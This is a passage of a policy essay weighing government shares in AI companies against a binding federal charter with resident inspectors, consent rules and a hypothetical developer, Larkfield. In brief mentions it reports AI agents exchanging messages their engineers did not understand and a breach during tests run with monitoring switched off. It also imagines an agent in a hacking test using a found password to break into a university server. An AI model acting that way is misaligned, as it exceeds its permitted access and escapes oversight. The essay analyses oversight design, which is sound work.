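R Street argues that even a small state stake leads to stagnation, citing Renault and two other European companies. The German state kept a large holding in Deutsche Telekom when it privatised the company in 1996. R Street blames that holding for the company's reluctance to replace its copper lines and for Germany's slow broadband, and contrasts Germany with Scandinavia. Germany did fall behind on fibre, but state ownership cannot explain the difference, because the Norwegian state owns more than half of Telenor and the Swedish state owns a larger share of Telia than the German state does of Deutsche Telekom.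 Deutsche Telekom has also become one of the most valuable telephone companies in the world, largely through its American subsidiary, T-Mobile.

Airbus, the other example, is a success by most measures. European governments set it up around 1970 because no private European company could challenge Boeing, and it has delivered more airliners than Boeing every year since 2019. R Street admits that Airbus came to rival Boeing but focuses its criticism on the A380, which ran two years late partly because factories in Germany and France used incompatible design software. The two governments then argued over whose workers should lose their jobs. The complaint is fair, and Airbus has done well since France and Germany gave up much of their power over its management in 2013. Airbus also received large government loans to develop its aircraft, so its shareholders were only part of the reason for its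 success.

The European cases suggest that governments cause the most trouble when they interfere with where a company puts its factories and jobs. The cases do not show that state ownership of shares slows invention.

Sanders's bill could slow American developers more directly. For each new share a company paid an engineer, it would have to issue another to the government, so paying staff in shares would dilute investors twice as much. Foreign competitors would not have that cost.

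### Whether Congress can force a transfer

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property without paying for it. The law professor Ilya Somin, whom Huddleston and DeHaven quote, calls the Sanders plan "a pretty obvious case of confiscation". In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers when it made them hand over part of their crop, even though the scheme was meant to help them by raising prices. If judges treated shares the same way, the government would owe investors about as much as the fund was worth.

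Supporters can reply that the bill imposes a tax, and the Supreme Court said in 2013 that taxes are not takings. Companies would issue new shares, so no existing ones would change hands. But the bill would still halve each investor's stake, and there is no close precedent for a tax that collects half of a business instead of money. The Constitution also requires Congress to divide a direct tax on property among the states by population, which would be unworkable here. That is probably why the bill calls its tax an excise on AI activity. The present Court would be more likely to strike the bill down than to uphold it, though a tax of 2% or 3%, paid in shares, would be easier to defend.

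OpenAI's offer avoids most of this, since a company may give its shares away. Congress would still have to create a fund, choose an agency to hold the shares and decide how to spend the proceeds, according to the American Action Forum. Huddleston and DeHaven doubt that such a gift would be voluntary when the government can investigate the company, buy from it or delay its models.

A gift of shares would also reduce the assets of OpenAI's charity, the OpenAI Foundation. If the company issued new shares to give the government 5%, every other owner's holding would shrink by a twentieth, and the foundation would lose up to about $8 billion of its $167 billion. California's attorney general could reasonably object that money pledged to all of humanity had gone to the American government, through a stake that would not help the government make the company safer.

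## The argument for a binding charter for AI developers

Shares in an AI company would bring a government money without helping it stop a dangerous model. A binding charter would leave the profits with investors. It would write into the developer's own founding document a public right to see what the company is doing and to stop it, in clauses that shareholders could not delete on their own. The case for one has five premises:

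1. AI changes too fast for rules written outside the company to keep up.
2. Officials with rights inside the company would know more and could act sooner.
3. The state would use those rights to make AI safer.
4. The company could not escape the charter by moving the work elsewhere.
5. The benefits would justify the delay and expense.

People who hold one of these premises often doubt another.

### Whether rules can keep pace

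In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) argues that a rapid advance in AI, like a military campaign, could not be managed by issuing regulations. Officials need time to draft and vet a rule, and many decisions would depend on technical questions that nobody had faced before. He concludes that effective oversight may need "an unusually close coupling between the company and the government", with examples ranging from regular meetings with a government task force to officials who work inside the company.

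Bostrom prefers a model close to the present one, in which companies with shareholders around the world work under government rules, and he is not campaigning for a charter. He also worries that a government might seize a successful AI company, so he wants governments to promise not to. In a preamble to a later version, he wrote that he did not have a very high level of conviction in the model.

The strongest objection is that legislators do not need to foresee every danger, because they can pass one broad law and let an agency issue orders under it within days. In June 2026 the US government stopped a model within days, without passing a new law or holding any rights within the company.

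### The order against Anthropic

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which set up a voluntary scheme for testing models. The National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the scheme covered. Developers could then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order rules out using the scheme as authority for compulsory licensing.

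Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look actively for security problems.

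The department relied on export law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two authorities that the department's letter cited. One is a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, although the letter covered all foreign nationals. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

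The essay doubts that either fits. A person who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic has released the technology to that person. The same export rules do not treat giving someone a finished program as releasing its source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the code from the program. This would weaken a reply from the department that rivals can copy a model by asking it enough questions.

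Two Republican and two Democratic members of Congress asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether the department had followed the notice and consultation steps the Act requires for emerging technology. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that a letter of this kind did not need the usual review by other departments. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, but the department withdrew the controls a week later, so a judge probably had little left to decide.

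The order is no longer in force, but the threat remains. Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they skipped the voluntary process. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request on 26 June and got clearance for a broad launch about two weeks later. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had finished the voluntary framework in August without publishing it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that it was still secret on 13 October.

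The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours technological progress, calls this an involuntary licensing regime in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reaches the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Just Security points out that an openly compulsory scheme would need a statute.

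The episode weakens the premise about pace, since officials outside the company acted within days of the release. But the letter did not explain which military uses the models made possible, and it cut off access for American hospitals and software firms as well as foreign spies. Officials who understood the models better might have found a narrower remedy.

### What inspectors learn, and what they do about it

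AI companies grant outside testers access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and for one release at a time, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that independent evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to answer for every important decision and an outside supervisor with the power to stop any of those decisions.

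Banking offers evidence on whether inspectors inside a company would do better. The federal Office of the Comptroller of the Currency grants charters to national banks and keeps examiners working full time inside the largest. Its examiners were inside Wells Fargo while employees opened accounts without customers' permission. In 2010 they asked a senior executive about 700 whistleblower complaints concerning sales incentives. The agency's own review in 2017 found no evidence that the examiners had made the bank investigate.

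Six years before the public did, the examiners had the kind of knowledge a charter is meant to provide, but they had no duty to act on it by a set date. A charter could impose that duty. It could less easily ensure that inspectors understood what they saw. When OpenAI's agents began exchanging messages in 2026, the company's own engineers saw the traffic and did not realise what it meant. Government inspectors would probably have missed its meaning too.

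### Whether the state would use the right for safety

The Center for American Progress imagines a president who secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuses it to the Democrats. He could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family had invested. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, fears that an administration able to delay a company's revenue could start with safety tests and go on to demand changes in models' output.

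Recent events make these fears reasonable. The Defense Department has been in court since early 2026 trying to label Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and Trump has signed an order against "woke AI". Even so, the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process "grounded in technical facts".

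Defenders of a charter can reply that presidents already have this power, with no published criteria and no deadline, so a charter would narrow it. The charter would do so only if Congress also stops the Commerce Department from using export letters to bypass it.

The state may also fail to use its right. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year so workers could check the reactor's lid for cracks. The owner asked for more time, and the agency let the plant run until February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold the pressure. The agency's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense.

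### Ways around a charter

A company bound by a charter can move its work to an affiliate the charter does not cover. The Chinese state's special rights at ByteDance applied to one subsidiary, and the group's global business lay outside it. A carefully drafted charter can prevent such moves by covering every affiliate.

Work can also pass to a competitor. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a developer that pauses alone may lose its place without making the world safer, because it cannot slow the others. If they are right, a charter for a single developer would mostly shift the danger to its rivals. To prevent that, the charter would have to bind every developer above some size, but it would then look much like ordinary regulation, and Chinese developers would still be outside it.

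### The price of waiting

A 30-day review would use up a sixth of a developer's six-month lead over its rivals. The developer would lose much less if its rivals faced the same delay. Customers would still wait longer for useful tools, including tools for repairing the security flaws that hackers exploit.

There are drawbacks besides delay. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and resident inspectors would create the same risk. Bostrom notes that investors may see heavy government control as effectively expropriation and demand protection from it.

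Whether a review is worth its cost depends on how much it lowers the chance of a disaster, which nobody knows. Suppose a review costs a developer and its customers $1 billion and a disaster would cost $500 billion. The review then pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. People who think a catastrophe is plausible will find that easier to believe than people who think it is fanciful.

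### Statutes and a FINRA for AI

Legislatures can impose duties on all large developers without changing their charters, as California's Senate Bill 53 already does. In September 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would override state AI laws, create a legal duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. A day later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress was far from agreement and that the president still opposed regulation.

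The other main proposal is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that brokerage firms must join and fund. FINRA writes and enforces their rules under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal in July 2026, reported that the administration was considering a similar body for AI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants one.

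Mark Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) gives the most detailed plan, which calls for an oversight body modeled on FINRA. Its independent governors would outnumber those from industry by two or three, and each new governor would need majority support from both groups. A federal agency would approve the body's rules and could write a rule itself if the body missed a deadline. Examiners would audit training, and models would have to pass safety tests even if the developer used them only internally. A levy on computing providers would pay for expert staff at around $1 million a year each.

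Thomas's best argument is that a private body would be more independent of the president, who can now dismiss the heads of federal agencies at will but could not dismiss the body's governors. He admits that Congress could in theory give an ordinary regulator the same money and flexibility, but he doubts that it would.

Critics doubt that industry money can pay for independent judgment. Nguyen and colleagues would spend it on shared testing equipment but not on setting standards. They cite the credit-rating agencies, whose fees came from the companies they rated and whose ratings lost the public's trust in 2008. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, thinks that self-regulatory bodies can play only a narrow role alongside public oversight. A 2009 review by FINRA, one such body, found that its examiners had missed several chances to investigate Allen Stanford, who ran a $7 billion fraud.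 Public regulators can fail too, as the SEC also missed chances to stop him.

| | California's Senate Bill 53 | Thomas's FINRA-style body | Federal release control, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the state's right | A very large training run | A training run of at least 10^26 operations | Hacking ability, or an export letter |
| What the state can see | Published safety plans and incident reports | Audits from training to daily use | What the developer shares |
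| Who decides | The attorney general, then a court | The body, then an agency, then a court | The administration |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Extra tests, fines or suspension | Loss of the right to serve foreign users |
| How long it lasts | Until the state changes the law | Until Congress changes the law | As long as the administration chooses |

A charter would add a lot to the federal control of 2026, including a legal basis, a deadline and a view of tests conducted long before release. It would add much less to Thomas's plan, which already covers internal models. Its remaining advantages are that the duties would pass automatically to anyone who bought the company, and that directors who knowingly ignored them would breach their duty to the company itself. A federal charter could also void a forbidden transfer of a model, so the recipient would have no right to keep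 it.

### How Congress could require a charter

Congress chartered its first bank in 1791, and in 1819 the Supreme Court upheld its power to charter another. Congress could create an AI company by statute, as it created Comsat. But the leading developers already exist, so it would have to require them to obtain federal charters under its power to regulate interstate commerce.

Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a federal charter requirement for large companies in the Accountable Capitalism Act of 2018. Companies with more than $1 billion in yearly receipts would have needed a charter from a new office in the Commerce Department. Their directors would have had to consider workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders, and employees would have elected at least 40% of them. If a state attorney general asked, the office could have revoked the charter of a company that repeatedly and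 seriously broke the law. The Senate never voted on the bill. An AI version could keep the charter requirement but base the threshold on computing power instead of revenue, and replace the rules on directors with safety rules.

Without legislation from Congress, a developer could voluntarily write into its Delaware charter a requirement that a public agency consent to its releases. The government could encourage this by favoring such companies when it awards contracts. Section 721 of the Defense Production Act would add pressure only if a foreign investor were involved.

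### Free speech and unconstitutional conditions

A charter that lets an official block a model may restrict speech before anyone hears it, and American courts object to that more than to punishment afterwards. Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment's protection of speech covers AI models. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that it covers computer source code. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's answers as speech. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) lists machine speech and expressive software among the questions that governments must confront before they constrain AI development.

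The safest course is to draft the charter as if the First Amendment applies. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film censorship law and set conditions for any such system. The censor must approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed time, must prove that the film is unprotected, and must get a quick ruling from a judge. A charter could copy those conditions. It could also limit the official's review to what a model enables people to do, such as breaking into a power station's computers, and exclude the opinions the model expresses.

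The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions limits what the state may demand in exchange for a benefit. Even if Congress could refuse a company a charter, it could not grant one on condition that the company gave up its freedom of speech. In 2013 the Supreme Court applied this doctrine when it held that Congress could not make groups declare their opposition to prostitution as a condition of receiving federal money to fight AIDS. Requiring AI developers to test for dangerous abilities is much easier to defend, because the requirement concerns the danger that justifies the charter.

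Resident inspectors raise a similar problem under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. In 2015 the Supreme Court counted only four industries in which it had allowed routine searches without a warrant or any prior review: liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards. Developers would argue that AI does not belong on that list. Congress could respond by letting a company take any demand to a judge before complying.

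Congress should also avoid appointing most of the directors. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment bound Amtrak, the passenger railway, as part of the government, partly because the government chose most of its board. Users could sue an AI developer in that position over its models' refusals.

### A draft charter for Larkfield

Larkfield is an invented American developer with several data centres and a large chatbot business. Its charter might contain these clauses:

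1. Larkfield needs consent to release, license or transfer any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or that exceeds a published score on tests of hacking or of help with biological weapons. If a model reaches a computer outside its test, Larkfield must stop the test within an hour and needs consent to restart it.
2. Six resident inspectors, employed by a federal agency, see the same records and test results as Larkfield's own safety staff and can question the same people.
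3. One named commissioner decides within 30 days of receiving a complete file and publishes the reasons. The commissioner may refuse only because of the dangers in clause 1. A judge may allow one extension of 30 days. If the commissioner misses the deadline, the government has consented. Larkfield may appeal to a court.
4. Larkfield's head of safety must also consent, and the company may not dismiss that person without the approval of its independent directors.
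5. If Larkfield acts without consent, it may not use more computing power for training than it used in the previous year until outside reviewers confirm that it has fixed the cause. It may go on serving customers with its existing models.
6. These clauses also bind every company that Larkfield controls and every company that receives its model weights.
7. The charter expires after five years, with one year's grace, unless Congress renews it. Without a charter, Larkfield may not train models above the threshold.

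Clause 3 makes consent the default because Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* recommends a maximum review period followed by release. The review period starts only when the file is complete, so Larkfield cannot obtain consent by default by withholding test results.

Clause 4 builds on Bostrom's argument that leaving AI in private companies under government oversight creates "a kind of dual veto", since each side has enough power to check the other. Bostrom does not spell out a rule that both must agree, but clause 4 does. This rule would stop a reckless company, and also a government that wanted Larkfield to hand over a dangerous model for military use.

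Giving both the commissioner and the head of safety a veto would stop more dangerous models but also block more safe ones. Suppose each would wrongly approve 20% of dangerous models and wrongly refuse 10% of safe ones. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 4% of dangerous models would be approved, but 19% of safe ones would be refused. Because both would rely on largely the same tests, their mistakes would often coincide, and the second veto would add less protection than this.

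Clause 5 borrows from the Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo's assets, but it would constrain Larkfield faster than that cap constrained the bank. If Larkfield's rivals triple their training power every year, Larkfield would have a third of theirs after one year under the clause and a ninth after two. Letting Larkfield serve existing customers avoids some of the harm that the Fed's cap did to the bank's borrowers.

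Clause 7 gives Larkfield's critics a regular hearing, as the East India Company's charter renewals did for its rivals. It also lets a few senators extract favours by delaying the vote, which is why there is a year's grace.

### A disputed release

Larkfield checks whether its new model helps beginners with a laboratory task that resembles one step in growing a virus. Of 50 volunteers who use the model, 16 succeed, compared with 12 of 50 who use only a search engine. The inspectors want to hold the release, but Larkfield says the difference is due to chance.

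Both positions are reasonable. The gap is 8 percentage points, and the margin of error is about 18. Larkfield would need around 240 volunteers in each group to bring the margin down to 8. The commissioner asks a judge for the extra 30 days, Larkfield runs a bigger trial, and meanwhile the commissioner lets a few vetted customers use the model.

If the new model would earn Larkfield an additional $15 million a day, a two-month wait costs it up to $900 million. Larkfield would probably still obey, because losing most of its training power relative to its rivals would cost more. The weak point is the commissioner's incentive to refuse. Approving a model that led to an epidemic would end the commissioner's career, while few people would blame the commissioner for a medicine that arrived two months late. Published reasons and an appeal reduce this bias but do not remove it.

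### An accident with an unreleased model

At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, an agent in one of Larkfield's hacking tests finds a password in a log file and uses it to enter a university's server. Clause 1 applies at once, because a machine can detect an outside connection and nobody has to decide whether it is serious. Larkfield stops the test. On Monday the inspectors read the logs, and the test resumes only when the commissioner and the head of safety agree.

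The federal scheme of 2026 has no rule for such a case because it deals with access to models before release. Senate Bill 53 might lead to a report afterwards. Thomas's oversight body could have required a safer test in advance, but its auditors might not have been on site.

The charter would fail if the alarm were off, as OpenAI's monitoring software was during the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. Larkfield should therefore have to prove that the alarm works before each test, and the inspectors should order surprise stops. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". Even with a working alarm, Larkfield would have up to an hour to respond, and several hundred agents could do a lot of damage in that time.

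### A president who wants flattering answers

Larkfield's next model gives blunt answers about the president's record. An aide calls the commissioner and suggests that approval might be easier to get if the answers were more favorable to the president.

The charter protects an honest commissioner well. It does not allow refusal on that ground, it requires the reasons to be public, and it gives Larkfield consent if the commissioner does nothing for 30 days. So the president dismisses the commissioner and appoints a loyal successor, who refuses the model because of an alleged hacking risk and classifies the evidence. Larkfield appeals, and a judge who can read the classified file compares it with the inspectors' report, which found no such risk. Larkfield probably wins after some months. Thomas's private board would do better here, because the president could not replace its members.

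The harder case is one in which Larkfield hears about the phone call and quietly retrains the model before submitting it. The commissioner approves it on the first day, and nothing in the record looks wrong. Requiring officials to publish every contact with Larkfield about a model would help if they obeyed. The First Amendment also forbids officials to coerce a company into changing its speech, but Larkfield would have to sue, and it may be reluctant to do so if it has government contracts to protect. The president could apply the same pressure through those contracts or through export letters, whatever the charter said.

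### A move of work abroad

Larkfield sets up a research company in another country, keeps 49% of the shares and sends it 100 researchers. If Larkfield also sends the weights of its best model, clause 6 applies, whatever the size of its stake. Ordinary export law would probably apply too, because weights, unlike a chatbot's answers, are the technology itself.

If Larkfield were careful, it would send no weights, and the new company could instead train a model from scratch on rented foreign computers, using what the researchers remember. Inspectors might persuade a court that Larkfield controls the company through its contracts, but that could take a year, and training the model might take only four months. No charter could stop the researchers from resigning and joining a foreign rival.

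Congress could still restrict what the foreign company sold in America. Thomas would bar American cloud providers from offering a foreign model until his proposed body had certified it. That would cover most business customers, though he accepts that a determined individual would find a way to use the model.
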